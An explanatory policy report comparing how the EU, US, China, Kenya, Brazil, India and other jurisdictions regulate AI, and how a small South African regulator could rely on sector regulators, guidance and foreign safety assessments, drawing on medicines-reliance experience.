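The US federal government has no general AI law. Park notes that President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025, and that the administration sought a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from the bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate on subjects such as child protection and intellectual property.

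At the federal level, the US relies largely on voluntary commitments, in which developers promise to test models before release and give government scientists access to them. The promises are not legally binding, but developers may find the government's requests hard to refuse because it buys their products and can restrict their exports. Namibia has no such leverage, so copying the voluntary commitments would give it little control over an American developer.

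### Testing, purchasing and guidance

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power over developers, so it tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 UK provisions on general-purpose AI, of which only 12 are binding. Those 12 are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Few middle-income countries could afford an institute of this size, but any of them can study the methods it publishes.

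Japan's government influences AI companies partly by buying from them. Its 2026 guideline on government use of generative AI includes check sheets that officials use when buying a system. The system has to pass a check before release and another after a major update to the model. The guideline doesn't bind companies that sell only to private customers, but a supplier that refuses to answer the questions on the check sheets can lose a government contract.

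Japanese companies also tend to follow ministry guidance that has no legal force. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients understand it to mean "obey". Companies may comply because they expect to deal with the same ministry for many years. A new South African regulator would have no such relationship with a developer in San Francisco, so its guidance might have little effect. The purchasing check sheet would be easier to copy, because a ministry can make the answers a condition of the contract.

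Singapore publishes voluntary testing tools for companies. AI Verify, its testing framework, names specific attacks to try, and a 2026 starter kit helps companies test applications built on language models. The tools cover problems such as prompt injection. A South African bank could use them on its customer service chatbot without waiting for a new law. However, a careless company can ignore them, and Singapore has not yet made a minimum set of safety tests mandatory.

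### China's filing rules

China regulates particular kinds of AI rather than having one general law. Park lists separate rules, introduced between 2022 and 2025, for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-made content. Companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

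The technical requirements behind these filings are unusually specific. The 2024 version required at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Officials can compare a number with a threshold much faster than they can judge a long safety report. But many of the questions concern political content, because the rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A democracy that copied the whole filing system would give its government a tool for censorship.

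A small regulator could instead keep a public register of AI services used for important decisions, listing each one's supplier, underlying model and complaints contact. This would take much less work because officials would not approve the models' answers.

### What each approach requires of the regulator

The staffing entries below that have no numbers are rough judgements.

| Approach | Who has the duty | Who checks | Staff needed | Sanction | What a small regulator could copy |
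|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Builder and deployer | Builder, outside assessors, national authorities | Many, with knowledge of each field | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The list of uses and the duty to inform people |
| EU, powerful models | Developer | AI Office | About 140 in the whole Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal | Definitions and incident reports |
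| South Korea | Developers and sellers | Science ministry | Ministry staff and several institutes | About $20,000; suspension | A yearly risk report from the largest developers |
| California and New York | Large frontier developers | State offices and attorneys general | Few, mainly lawyers and incident staff | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York | Published safety plans and protection for whistleblowers |
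| US federal government | Developers, by agreement | Government scientists | Specialist testers | None in the agreements | Very little |
| UK | None on model developers | AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | None | Published test methods |
| Japan | Suppliers to the government | The ministry that is buying | Trained purchasing staff | Loss of a contract | The check sheets |
| Singapore | None; use is voluntary | The company itself | A small team to maintain the tools | None | The testing tools |
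| China | Public AI services | Internet regulator | Many, in national and provincial offices | Orders to correct or suspend | A short public register |

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Most governments outside the US and China have chosen guidance over binding rules. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

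The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together just over half. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies directly.

The gap is clearest in the rules on testing. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which only six are binding. Ninety of the 136 allow or require a company or public body to assess itself. A small regulator that copied these rules would need fewer staff, but it would have to rely on companies to find and admit their own mistakes.

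South Africa was the only jurisdiction with nothing in any of the four areas. The study considered its draft AI policy, but the government had already withdrawn it. General laws still restrict how South African companies use AI, but the study left out those that don't address general-purpose AI. For example, a bank that misuses personal data in a chatbot can break South Africa's data protection law.

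The study's account of South Korea needs a correction. Its summary says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its main text lists Article 30 of the Korean law as a binding provision that applies to them. Article 30(3) only asks companies to "endeavor" to have high-impact systems verified and certified, according to lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko in Chambers' *A New Era for AI*. KLRI (2026), a Korean institute that translates the country's laws, gives the article's title as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness".

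Article 30 therefore doesn't require developers to have their models tested, and the study's summary is right on that point. But Article 32 requires them to assess the risks of the most powerful systems, which would be hard to do well without testing, and to send the results to the ministry. The law leaves the methods to the ministry and doesn't require an independent evaluator, so the EU's duty to test is more explicit.

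Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so their 22% figure is not an estimate for the whole world. They built their four areas partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU come out as the most complete. They also recorded what the documents require, not what companies do, so the figure is good evidence about the form of these rules but weaker evidence about their effect. Japanese guidance, for example, counts as weak even where every supplier follows it.

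### The case for copying the EU

The AI Act would save drafters a lot of work. It is the only binding law in the study that distinguishes general-purpose models from systems built on them, which makes it easier to tell whether a duty falls on a Californian developer or a bank in Johannesburg. The EU also publishes guidance that other countries can adapt. Lawyers who know the Act could advise local companies, which matters in a country where few lawyers specialise in AI.

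Copying the Act could also help exporters. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. A Cape Town firm that sells recruitment software in Germany will need to comply with EU rules anyway, and similar rules at home would spare it a second set of paperwork. This benefit is limited, because a South African test certificate would not be valid in Europe without a separate agreement. A firm that sells only to South African shops would bear the costs of compliance with no exports to benefit.

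The best argument for the EU model is that it protects the people affected by a decision. A rejected job applicant usually has no contract with the company that built the software, so she can't rely on one for protection. Korean civil-society groups wanted EU-style rules for this reason, including bans on some practices. In countries with high unemployment, employers can reject hundreds of people for each vacancy, and a fault in the software could keep the same person out of many jobs.

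Some middle-income countries have passed general AI laws. Peru's detailed rules took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's AI law took effect in March. Bills in Kenya and Brazil would also create broad duties. It is too early to know whether any of these laws will reduce harm. The same is true of most of the EU's high-risk rules, which no company has yet had to follow.

### The case against copying the EU

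The EU AI Act depends on institutions that many countries don't have. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein points out that the Act assumes trained regulators and assessment bodies. She leads AI strategy work in the Cayman Islands, which has 89,000 people and no dedicated AI regulator. By her account, the EU allocated about €1 billion to implement and enforce the Act and still fell behind schedule. The Cayman Islands plans to train its financial regulator and ombudsman to handle AI instead of creating a new authority.

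South Africa is much larger, with experienced regulators and a national body that accredits laboratories and inspectors, so it could develop AI assessors over time. If it required outside assessments before it had those assessors, local firms would have to wait or hire foreign assessors at foreign prices. Multinationals could absorb the cost, so a rule meant to control powerful companies could protect them from competition.

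The EU also had a reason to pass a single detailed law, because companies might otherwise have faced 27 different national laws within its single market. Other countries don't have this reason, and Park notes that South Korea borrowed the EU's approach without it. South Africa already has one national market, so it could begin by regulating AI in hiring and lending without creating barriers between its provinces.

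Copying a foreign law does not guarantee support at home either. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect Chile's AI bill to pass in its current form. One said the government's version was closely modelled on the EU's law and that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. In Canada, a general AI bill expired in January 2025 without becoming law.

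These objections are much weaker against copying only parts of the Act. A government can adopt the EU's list of high-risk uses and require employers to tell job applicants about their use of AI without requiring a conformity assessment for every system. The duties on powerful models are harder to transfer. South Africa could copy Article 55, but without the AI Office's staff and the leverage the EU has from controlling access to its market, it might never obtain developers' test results. Whether South Africans benefit from the EU's enforcement anyway is disputed.

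Simplifying the Act can also cause problems if drafters cut the wrong parts. Drawing on South Korea's experience, Park advises keeping the roles of developers, sellers and deployers separate, even in a short law, and using international technical standards for the details. South Korea merged these roles into one category, "AI business operator", and officials then had to clarify in guidelines who had which obligations to whom. A small regulator would save more work by covering fewer uses of AI and stating clearly who is responsible for each than by merging roles.

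## Choosing between a general AI law, existing regulators and guidance

Once a government knows which duties it can enforce, it has to choose their legal form. It can pass a general AI law, a single statute covering every field. It can let the regulators of banks, medicine or personal data use the powers they already have. Or it can publish guidance, which companies are free to ignore. Most countries combine these routes, and the best choice may differ between duties. The timings in the table are rough judgements based on the cases that follow.

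| | General AI law | Existing regulators | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A new office or a much larger old one | A few specialists in each regulator | A small drafting team |
| Speed | Often three years or more, plus time to write detailed rules | Six months to a year | A few months |
| Reach | Every field and, on paper, foreign developers | Organisations the regulator already supervises | Anyone willing to follow it |
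| Typical failure | The bill stalls, or passes without staff to enforce it | Some fields have no regulator, and developers escape | Careless companies ignore it |

### Kenya's AI Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would give most of the regulatory work to one new office, the AI Commissioner. According to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the Commissioner could inspect premises and systems, summon witnesses, demand information from AI providers and impose fines. The Commissioner would also investigate complaints, audit systems and keep a public register of high-risk systems.

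The Commissioner's post would be hard to fill because candidates need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years' experience managing institutions. The president could remove the Commissioner on a minister's recommendation, for reasons that include incompetence. The Public Service Commission would hear the case first, but a Commissioner would still have reason to be cautious when investigating that minister's department. The National Assembly would provide most of the office's funding, but the digest does not state the amount. The office could also accept gifts, which would create a conflict of interest if they came from a company it supervises.

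The bill sorts AI systems into four risk levels. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* gives examples of each:

- **Unacceptable risk:** social scoring by the government or software that manipulates people's thinking. The bill bans these.
- **High risk:** systems that influence health care, banking, education or policing. Companies must assess these before use.
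- **Limited risk:** chatbots and AI-made media. Users must know that they are dealing with AI.
- **Minimal risk:** spam filters and video games, which remain largely unregulated.

The high-risk level is very broad. According to the digest, it covers systems used in critical sectors, including agriculture and finance, whereas the EU lists particular uses, such as credit scoring. A start-up that identifies crop diseases from photographs might therefore have the same duties as a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. A minister would write the detailed criteria after the bill passed, so Parliament would vote without knowing how many systems the Commissioner would have to oversee.

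Companies that build or use high-risk systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights, keep datasets and documentation, and make the systems' decisions explainable. Separate clauses cover effects on workers. Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the assessment could face a fine of up to KSh5 million (about $40,000), two years in prison, or both. Lesser offences would carry a fine of up to KSh1 million or six months in prison. One of these is breaking the Commissioner's ethical guidelines in a way that harms someone, which would turn guidance into criminal law. Directors who knew of an offence and did too little to prevent it would also be guilty.

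The threat of arrest would be much greater for the founder of a small company in Nairobi than for the directors of a frontier developer, whom Kenya would struggle to arrest.

Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, argues that local firms could not comply with Kenya's AI bill. Many Kenyan developers take open models made elsewhere and adapt them for farming, lending or health care. The bill would require audit trails for training data, but a firm that didn't train the model has no such records. Ngugi objects to making it a crime not to produce them.

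The complaint is fair, although it applies to only part of the paperwork. A Kenyan lender can't document what data an American company used to train a model three years ago, but it can record which version it uses, what data it added and how often the finished product wrongly rejects borrowers. The closest offence in the digest is failing to submit a required report, which carries the lower penalty. Drafters could solve much of the problem by requiring each firm to document only what it did itself and what its supplier has published. The EU also requires many model developers to give technical information to the companies that build on their models, but a Kenyan regulator would struggle to enforce that duty.

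Ngugi and TechCabal also worry that the Commissioner's work would overlap with that of the data protection and communications regulators. The bill would partly address this by letting the Commissioner delegate powers to any regulator set up by an Act of Parliament. The central bank could then check AI used in lending. But the Commissioner would decide whether to delegate, and new agencies seldom start by giving up powers.

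In October 2026 the Kenyan Senate's technology committee rejected the bill. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that members found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on December 4 that the committee wants legislation to wait for a national AI policy.

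In the meantime, Kenya still has its data protection law and rules for particular sectors, which it has mainly relied on so far (EY, 2026). TechCabal notes that courts used existing laws to halt Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises. But Kenyans will have to wait for the bill's right to an explanation and human review of automated decisions. The bill's deepfake rules may also come too late for the 2027 elections. Ngugi thought those rules worth keeping, and Parliament could pass them separately without creating a Commissioner.

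### Why Brazil's bill has stalled

Brazil's Senate unanimously approved Bill 2338/2023 on December 10, 2024. The Senate's version bans some uses of AI, puts extra duties on high-risk systems and lets people demand an explanation and human review of important decisions. It also includes duties for general-purpose models and some clauses about workers. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation.

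The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. According to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with the deputy responsible for the bill that the deputy would publish his opinion on May 19, 2026, and the Chamber would vote on May 27. Neither happened. In June, Motta said that deputies were still drafting the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Those talks matter because the Senate must consider any changes the Chamber makes.

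By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. On October 1 the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

TozziniFreire, a Brazilian law firm, blames the delay on political deadlock, the electoral calendar and disagreement over sensitive provisions, including one that would make developers pay authors and artists whose work they use for training. A dispute over these payments can therefore delay protection for people refused a loan by software. Delays also affect the digital markets bill, on which the Chamber postponed a vote again in November (Altoé, 2026, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*).

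The bill also had a constitutional weakness. In Brazil only the president can propose laws that reorganise the federal executive, so a bill that began in the Senate couldn't safely give new functions to federal agencies. In December 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill to create a national AI system coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD, so Congress now has to agree on two connected bills. Drafters elsewhere should find out early who can legally propose a new regulator.

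In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill on the rights of consumers who use AI, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It covers transparency, human review, data deletion and audits for discrimination. Committee approval is only an early step, but the bill leaves out many of the questions that divide Congress.

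### Bills in Nigeria and Chile

Nigeria's 2025 digital economy bill covers AI as part of a wider law. Schwab and colleagues report that it would let a regulator accredit AI auditors and require the minister to publish a yearly report on compliance and the effects on each sector. Kenya's bill would also introduce accredited auditors. According to TechCabal, Nigeria's proposed penalties are higher than Kenya's.

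Chile's government introduced its AI bill in 2024. Under the bill, companies would classify their own systems by risk and would not need official approval before selling them. A new data protection agency would enforce the rules. This avoids creating a second regulator but gives an untested agency two large jobs at once.

All four bills would require AI providers to assess large-scale risks, and none had become law by July 30, 2026, when Schwab and colleagues finished collecting their data. Such a duty is easy to include in a bill but harder to pass, because it gives companies a reason to oppose the whole bill.

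### Laws in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru

In December 2025, Vietnam passed a general AI law that divides AI systems into three risk levels. The law took effect in March 2026, but systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. Kazakhstan's law, which took effect in January 2026, bans uses such as social scoring and covert manipulation and requires companies to label AI-made content.

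Peru passed a short AI law in July 2023, but its government didn't issue the detailed rules until September 2025. Companies have one to four years to comply, depending on their sector, and those in sectors such as health and finance must comply first.

These laws have not yet faced a real test of enforcement. By December 2026, Vietnamese officials could hardly have punished a bank for a system it was already using that March, because the bank still had months to comply. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws quickly, but their legislators seldom resist the government, so that speed is a poor guide for Kenya or Brazil. Peru's more relevant experience shows that a legislature can pass general principles quickly, but companies have little to follow until officials write the details.

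### How a bank supervisor can act without a new law

As a condition of its licence, a bank must manage its risks, including those from services it buys from other companies. A bank supervisor can therefore publish a short guidance note explaining what this duty means for AI, without a vote in parliament. The supervisor might ask banks to list their AI systems, test credit models for unfair rejections and plan for a supplier's failure. If a bank ignored the note, the supervisor could use its existing powers to order changes, make the bank hold more capital or stop it from opening new lines of business.

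The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has taken this approach. In a 2026 guidance note, it told financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Schwab and colleagues, who describe the note, call this ordinary supplier risk management, applied to AI because banks now buy it. The Emirates are far richer than South Africa, but the method needs few new officials because the banks pay for the reviews.

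This use of existing institutions is common. Four in five of the governance bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Independent checks were concentrated in financial supervision and data protection, where they were already normal practice. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, for example, the data protection commissioner used an existing power to accredit the bodies that certify AI systems.

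South Africa has laws that regulators could use in the same way. Its credit law lets a rejected applicant ask the lender for the main reason, and its data protection law restricts important decisions made solely by automated processing. The credit regulator could issue guidance telling lenders that "the model gave you a low score" is not an adequate reason. It could not use guidance to create a duty with no basis in the law, because a lender could challenge that in court.

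Brazil shows that sector regulators can move quickly. The Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution on AI in February 2026, due to take effect in August, while the general AI bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies. Under the resolution, according to TozziniFreire, doctors keep the final say on diagnosis and treatment, and AI systems may not give patients a diagnosis directly. Hospitals that build or buy AI must set up internal controls. The securities regulator has created a division that will write guidelines on the use of AI.

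Rules made by existing regulators can still be vague. Brazil's telecommunications regulator requires companies to follow eight principles when they use AI, including fairness, pluralism and sustainability. An inspector can check whether a phone company tells customers they are talking to a chatbot, but it is much less clear how to measure the pluralism of software that manages network traffic.

### Why sector regulators rarely reach developers

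Brazil's medical council can discipline a doctor who lets software deliver a diagnosis, but it has no such power over the developer of a chatbot that a patient consults at home. Similarly, according to Schwab and colleagues, the electoral court's 2026 rules apply to whoever distributes fake campaign material but not to the developer of the model that made it.

A bank can pass some of its duties on to suppliers through contracts. If the supervisor expects test results, the bank can refuse to buy from a software company that won't provide them. This works well with a local supplier that needs the sale, but a frontier developer can offer a medium-sized South African bank its standard terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

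Schwab and colleagues found only two jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, where binding rules that cover the whole economy already require AI providers to assess large-scale risks. Both had to pass a new statute, so a statute is probably necessary to impose direct duties on developers, but it isn't sufficient for a country with little leverage over them.

Relying on existing regulators also leaves gaps in domestic oversight. Banks and hospitals have supervisors who visit them, but a landlord who uses software to screen tenants may have none. Where several regulators have a role, each sees only part of the problem, which is another reason to have one office receive all incident reports.

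### India's guidelines

India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of the harms AI can cause. Where a review finds a gap, the government can amend the relevant law.

The guidelines set out seven principles adapted from the work of a committee set up by India's central bank. They propose a group of senior officials to coordinate ministries and regulators, with an expert committee to advise it. The country's AI Safety Institute would help with testing and research. The guidelines encourage companies to publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain, but the law does not require either.

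India has used binding rules as well as guidance. Its guidelines helped identify which laws needed attention, and a February 2026 amendment to its internet rules created legal duties for platforms. They must label AI-made audio and video and remove unlawful material within hours of an official order. A platform that fails to do so can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

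This approach suits a country with experienced regulators and many existing laws to amend. It is weaker where a ministry only publishes principles. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks require anyone to send the results to a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. A company may therefore record a danger without any official seeing it. Asking companies for a copy would take almost no effort, but it helps only if officials have time to read it.

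### Botswana, Namibia, Jordan and Tunisia

None of these four countries had passed a general AI law by the end of 2025. Botswana had the newest law to build on, a data protection act that took effect in January 2025. Jordan had a data protection law from 2023, a national AI strategy and an ethics charter. Tunisia's data protection law is much older, dating from 2004, but it provides a regulator that has some experience. Namibia was still working on a data protection law.

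Whether a country already has a data protection law matters more than its lack of an AI law. In Botswana or Jordan, the data protection regulator could publish guidance on automated decisions and enforce it under the existing act. Namibia would first need to pass its data protection law, which could include a right to human review. That would be much quicker than writing a general AI law and staffing a second regulator.

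### Do sandboxes work?

A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator lets selected companies test a product, sometimes under relaxed rules. The companies get advice and some protection from penalties, and officials learn how the technology works before they write rules for it.

Brazil's data protection authority opened an AI sandbox without waiting for the general AI bill. TozziniFreire reports that the authority chose three companies, working on railway management, a medical assistant and the security of AI agents. The first cycle began in March 2026, and the programme was due to run until December. Participants tried methods that others could reuse. One tests its product with artificial data to avoid exposing real people's information, and another replaces names with codes in a secure environment.

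The first report, published in July, also found that the companies and the university centre supporting them needed to communicate better. The first cycle mainly covered setting up the test environments and listing the difficulties, and it offers no evidence yet that the products became safer or that Brazil will write better rules.

The best evidence comes from financial technology in the UK. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the British regulator's sandbox. Investors seem to have taken admission as a good sign. Because the study measured funding, we can't infer from it whether customers suffered less harm.

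A sandbox also reaches very few companies. If a regulator needs nine months to guide three companies, it can't supervise a market of 2,000 systems that way. It should choose cases that answer a question it faces, such as how a hospital can test a medical assistant in a language with little data. The penalties also have to be proportionate. Under Kenya's bill, breaking a sandbox's conditions could bring the full KSh5 million fine or two years in prison. A founder who feared those penalties might stay out, and the regulator would learn nothing from that company.

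### Staged start dates and review clauses

A staged law brings in duties one at a time. Peru phases them in by sector, and Vietnam gives systems already in use extra time to comply. These schedules give companies time to prepare but don't ensure that the regulator will be ready.

The EU's delay to its high-risk rules shows the danger of setting a deadline too early. The technical standards and many national authorities were not ready for the original date. Companies that had prepared early gained little from it, and others learned that a deadline might move. Phasing in a law probably works better when the duties that are easiest to check come first. A country could begin with notices to customers, add a register a year later, and require full assessments only in sectors where a regulator has hired people who can review them.

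Review clauses require the legislature or a minister to look at the law again after a set time. There is little evidence on how well they work for AI because most of the laws are new. Kenya's bill contains the beginnings of a good one. The Commissioner would have to report each year on obstacles to achieving the law's aims, and a minister would have to present the report to Parliament within 14 days of receiving it. The report would be more useful if it listed, for each duty, how many checks the office had made and how many breaches it had found, so that readers could easily identify a duty that nobody had checked in three years.

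A stricter version would let an unchecked duty expire unless Parliament renewed it. This would remove useless paperwork, but it would also reward companies that lobbied to keep the regulator short of money. It is safer to require a public vote on whether to fund the duty, change it or repeal it.

### Choosing a route for each duty

Whether a country needs an AI law is easier to decide one duty at a time, though arguments about it often treat all duties alike. A government can ask these questions about each duty, in order.

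1. **Does an existing law already cover the harm?** If so, the regulator can publish guidance on how the law applies to AI. Explaining why a lender rejected someone is a good example.
2. **If not, can an existing regulator make a binding rule?** A medical council or bank supervisor may be able to do so within months. It should first check that its founding law gives it the power.
3. **If no regulator has the power, can a short amendment provide it?** Adding human review to a data protection law needs Parliament, but it doesn't need a new agency.
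4. **Does the same gap appear in several fields?** A general law is then worth the effort, because separate amendments would leave people with different rights at the bank, the clinic and the school. Existing regulators can still do most of the enforcement.
5. **Is it unclear what the duty should be?** Guidance or a small sandbox can provide evidence, as long as the government sets a date for deciding what comes next.

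The answers depend on which institutions a country already has.

| Conditions | Route to start with | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sector regulators, as in South Africa, Brazil and India | Sector rules and guidance | Fields that no regulator covers |
| A working data protection authority but few AI specialists, as in Kenya | Guidance on automated decisions, then short amendments | Whether the authority can afford the extra work |
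| No data protection law, as in Namibia at the end of 2025 | A data protection law with rules on automated decisions | Delay while drafters add AI topics |
| Similar harms in many fields, with a budget for enforcement | A short general law with staged duties | Vague risk levels that cover too many systems |
| Developers abroad are the main concern | A statute, combined with other forms of pressure | Duties that the state can't enforce |

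The political risk of starting with existing regulators is that a government can point to a few guidance notes as a reason never to legislate, while the people whom no regulator protects have little influence. One safeguard is to agree in advance on what would trigger a law. The office that receives complaints could count those that no regulator had the power to handle, and the minister could be required to propose an amendment once the number passed a published limit. Parliament would then have evidence of a particular gap, and closing it may be easier to agree on than a general AI law.

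## Using other countries' safety assessments and sharing expertise

A regulator with a dozen staff can't test every AI model that the country's banks and ministries use, but it can use the findings of better-equipped bodies abroad and check only what differs locally. Medicines regulators have done this for decades and call it reliance. South Africa used it to help clear thousands of overdue applications, and its experience gives some idea of how much work reliance saves and what hinders it.

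### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Guidance from the UN's health agency, WHO (2021), defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment when making one's own decision. The relying regulator remains responsible for that decision. It can rely on others to different degrees:

- **Recognition:** The regulator accepts a foreign decision without assessing the product again. This usually requires a binding legal agreement.
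- **Abridged review:** The regulator reads the foreign assessment report and examines only selected evidence, such as whether a medicine stays stable in a hotter climate.
- **Joint review:** Several regulators assess one application together, share their findings and then decide separately.

Before relying on a foreign assessment, the regulator has to confirm that the medical product is the same one the foreign authority assessed, with the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use. WHO calls this "sameness". It also advises regulators to publish a list of the authorities they rely on and the criteria for choosing them. Reliance still needs local staff who can understand the foreign report and notice where it doesn't apply.

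### How South Africa cleared its medicines backlog

When the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) opened in February 2018, it inherited about 16,000 undecided applications from its predecessor, many of them for changes to existing medicines. *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* (Moeti, Litedu and Joubert, 2023) found that the predecessor took a median of 2,092 days, nearly six years, to approve a generic medicine. In December 2022, SAHPRA (2022) announced that it had cleared the backlog, helped by reliance (drawing on other regulators' assessments) and a quicker, risk-based review.

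*Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023) compared applications that had an abridged review with applications in the same project that had a full review.

| Median time in days | Abridged review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and manufacturing, new medicines | 125 | 284 |
| Clinical evidence, new medicines | 230 | 329 |
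| Chemistry and manufacturing, generics | 122 | 272 |
| Resubmission to authorisation, new medicines | 446 | 619 |

SAHPRA saved even more time on factory inspections. Its own inspections took about six months to complete, but staff could check another regulator's inspection report in two or three hours.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of reliance. Large multinationals were more likely to supply complete foreign reports, and their applications may have been better prepared in other ways. Several of the researchers, including SAHPRA's chief executive, worked for the agency.

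The main obstacle was getting the foreign reports. Only 20–30% of applications came with the full, uncensored report that an abridged review required. Companies gave SAHPRA more than 130 letters authorising it to request reports directly from foreign regulators, but it received fewer than five full reports this way.

Moeti and colleagues, who also worked at SAHPRA, concluded that reliance had not reduced the generics backlog as much as the authority had hoped. They preferred the risk-based review, in which evaluators spend less time on well-known products. They reported that it cut the median time for the main scientific assessment from 501 days to 68, but the 68 days appear to leave out the wait for an evaluator, a median of 431 days. The median time from resubmission to registration fell much less, from 591 days to 511.

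SAHPRA also had to contract 63 outside evaluators, 48 of them from abroad, with money from the National Treasury and donors such as the Gates Foundation. The project still finished 16 months late. Hattingh, Joubert and Viljoen (2026), in *Transitioning regulatory authorities in South Africa*, report that the median approval time fell from 2,124 days in 2018 to 783 in 2020. They credit reliance along with other reforms, including the new authority's independence and its right to keep the fees it charges. A government that adopts reliance without similar funding and staff should expect a smaller improvement.

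### What African joint reviews achieved

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing medicines together in 2013 under the name ZaZiBoNa. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part, though some lack the staff to assess applications. A company sends the same file to each country where it wants to sell a medicine. Two lead assessors review the file, a wider group agrees on a recommendation, and each national regulator makes its own decision.

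By December 2021 the group had assessed 333 applications. The median time to a recommendation was 12 months, compared with a target of nine. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* reports that 20% of the 203 applications finished by October 2019 received a negative recommendation and 56% a positive one, while companies withdrew the rest.

*Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the nine regulators that assess applications. All nine said that joint work had improved their assessors' skills, but only two thought it led to faster approvals. Eight wanted a regional unit to receive and track applications. The work also took up much of the smaller regulators' time, and six of Namibia's eight assessors took part.

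The median time for East Africa's joint medicine reviews fell from 553 to 259 days, according to *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026). Delays then arose at the national regulators, which were supposed to register a recommended medicine within three months. *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* reports that some manufacturers waited over a year. Companies sometimes chose not to register in every country, so regulators weren't responsible for all the missing registrations.

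### Which AI safety documents exist

An AI unit in Pretoria would have plenty to read, though the most detailed documents are often confidential.

| Document | Who can read it | What a small unit could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | Anyone, for most leading developers | Which dangers the developer tests for and which results would delay a release |
| System card, a report issued with a new model | Anyone | Test results and known weaknesses, as the developer presents them |
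| California filings | Safety plans and model reports are public; incident reports are confidential | Whether the developer's plan matches its report on a particular model |
| EU filings | Mainly the AI Office; developers publish summaries in some cases | The fullest account of the risks, if the unit could obtain it |
| UK AI Security Institute reports | Some are public | Outside test results on dangers such as hacking |
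| Reports by METR and other private assessors | Many are public, some with details removed | Outside test results on dangers such as loss of control |

None of these documents is an approval. AI assessors usually report what they found and leave the decision about release to the developer, whereas a foreign medicines regulator examines a company's evidence and decides whether people may use the product. South Africa therefore has no foreign decision on a model's overall safety to recognise. The closest equivalent to recognition is an abridged review of the evidence.

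South Africa also doesn't require anyone to register a frontier model before offering it there. An AI unit would have to apply its conclusions where the state already makes decisions, such as when a ministry buys software or a bank supervisor reviews a lender's use of AI.

### How a small unit would check a model

Suppose the agency that pays South Africa's social grants wants to buy an assistant that answers questions in isiZulu and English. The supplier built it on a frontier model and sends the unit the developer's system card and an outside assessor's report.

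The unit would first check that both documents describe the model the agency would get. Developers can change an online model without changing its name, and the supplier may have trained it further or removed a filter. The assistant may also have tools that the assessor never tested. A report on a chatbot that only answers questions is poor evidence about an agent that can change which bank account receives a grant.

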